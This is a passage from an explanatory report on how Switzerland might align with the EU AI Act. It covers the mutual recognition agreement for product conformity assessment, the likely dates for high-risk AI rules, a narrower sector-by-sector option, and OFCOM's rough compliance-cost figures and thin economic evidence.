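The AI component has to meet the EU's requirements in every case after the first. Extending the MRA would remove the need for a second assessment body and a representative, but the manufacturer would still have to make the software comply. The manufacturer might also avoid dealing with two bodies by having one in the EU assess the whole machine, since the MRA works in both directions. That would be simpler for the manufacturer, but Swiss assessment bodies would lose the business.

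Medical devices show that matching EU law is not enough to secure mutual recognition. The EU adopted a new regulation on them in 2017, which took effect in May 2021, and Switzerland passed corresponding legislation. But the EU refused to update the MRA because talks with Switzerland on wider institutional questions had made too little progress. Since then, Swiss manufacturers selling in the EU have needed an assessment by a body there and a local representative. OFCOM warned that the same could happen to machinery, construction products and toys as the EU revises its rules for them. The cutting machine could then lose recognition even for its ordinary parts.

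This weakens the main economic argument for approach 3, because Switzerland cannot extend recognition without the EU's agreement.

#### The timetable

OFCOM expected the requirements for AI in these products to apply from August 2027, which now looks like the earliest date. The AI Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, would delay the high-risk rules if adopted, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), which describes the position in April 2026. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have allowed a delay until August 2028 for AI in products.

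OFCOM thought the MRA could be extended only after a wider package of Swiss-EU agreements enters into force, in 2028 at the earliest. Switzerland and the EU concluded negotiations on the package in December 2024, shortly before the overview appeared. But the package needs the Swiss parliament's approval and may also go to a popular vote. Judging by the headline of watson's interview with Jans, the agreements were still under political debate in late November 2026.

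If the EU keeps the August 2027 date, exporters will face at least several months of double assessment. A delay to 2028 could avoid most of that period if the Swiss-EU package takes effect on the earliest possible date and an AI extension follows quickly, but neither condition is certain to be met.

#### A narrower way to align

Switzerland might not need a general AI law to solve the trade problem. OFCOM wrote that avoiding new barriers would mean adapting Swiss product rules in the 12 sectors and extending the MRA. Lawmakers could in principle do that sector by sector. Swiss law on technical barriers to trade already requires technical rules to be aligned with those of the country's most important trading partners. OFCOM argued that one comprehensive product law would be more uniform, but a narrower alignment would spare companies outside those sectors.

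The government's February 2025 decision allows this, but its instructions on trade are weaker. OFCOM wrote that the plan for non-legislative measures would take particular account of compatibility with the approaches of Switzerland's main trading partners. Industry codes and sector dialogues may help companies prepare for EU rules, but they cannot create the equivalent legal duties that an extended MRA would require.

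### What the rules would cost

OFCOM judged that it could not make a serious estimate of the costs because it had only sketched the three approaches. It assumed that continuing sector by sector would be cheapest, since that adds no new coordination or institutions. For EU-style rules, it used figures from the European Commission's April 2021 impact assessment. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to 4-5% of the investment in a high-risk AI system, and that conformity assessment would cost a further 2-5%.

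For a company that invests EUR 1 million in a high-risk AI system, compliance would cost up to EUR 40,000-50,000 and assessment another EUR 20,000-50,000. The total could reach EUR 100,000, a tenth of the investment. The company would have none of these costs if the system were not high-risk.

These numbers are rough because they come from an assessment of the Commission's first draft, three years before the EU adopted the final text. They are also of little help in deciding what Switzerland should do. A company that already sells high-risk systems in the EU has to bear the costs anyway, and OFCOM expected approach 3 to add little or nothing for it. The new burden would fall on those that develop or use high-risk systems only in Switzerland. OFCOM gave no figure for the cost of a second assessment body and an EU representative, which is the relevant cost for exporters.

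The other economic evidence is also thin. OFCOM found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market and did not have time to collect its own. It described the EU as the main market for Swiss AI products and services, but inferred this from trade relations and geography, not from sales data. It also sent companies a questionnaire about the AI Act's effects but received very few replies, probably because the Act was too new for companies to have experience of it.

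Business participants in meetings with OFCOM were generally critical of adopting the AI Act in full. Many wanted Switzerland to wait and see how EU states applied it. They also asked for no "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go further. The meetings are a useful record of companies' fears, but they cannot show how many companies would gain from easier access to the EU or how many would face new compliance costs. Without those two numbers, OFCOM could not establish whether EU-style rules would help or harm the Swiss economy overall.
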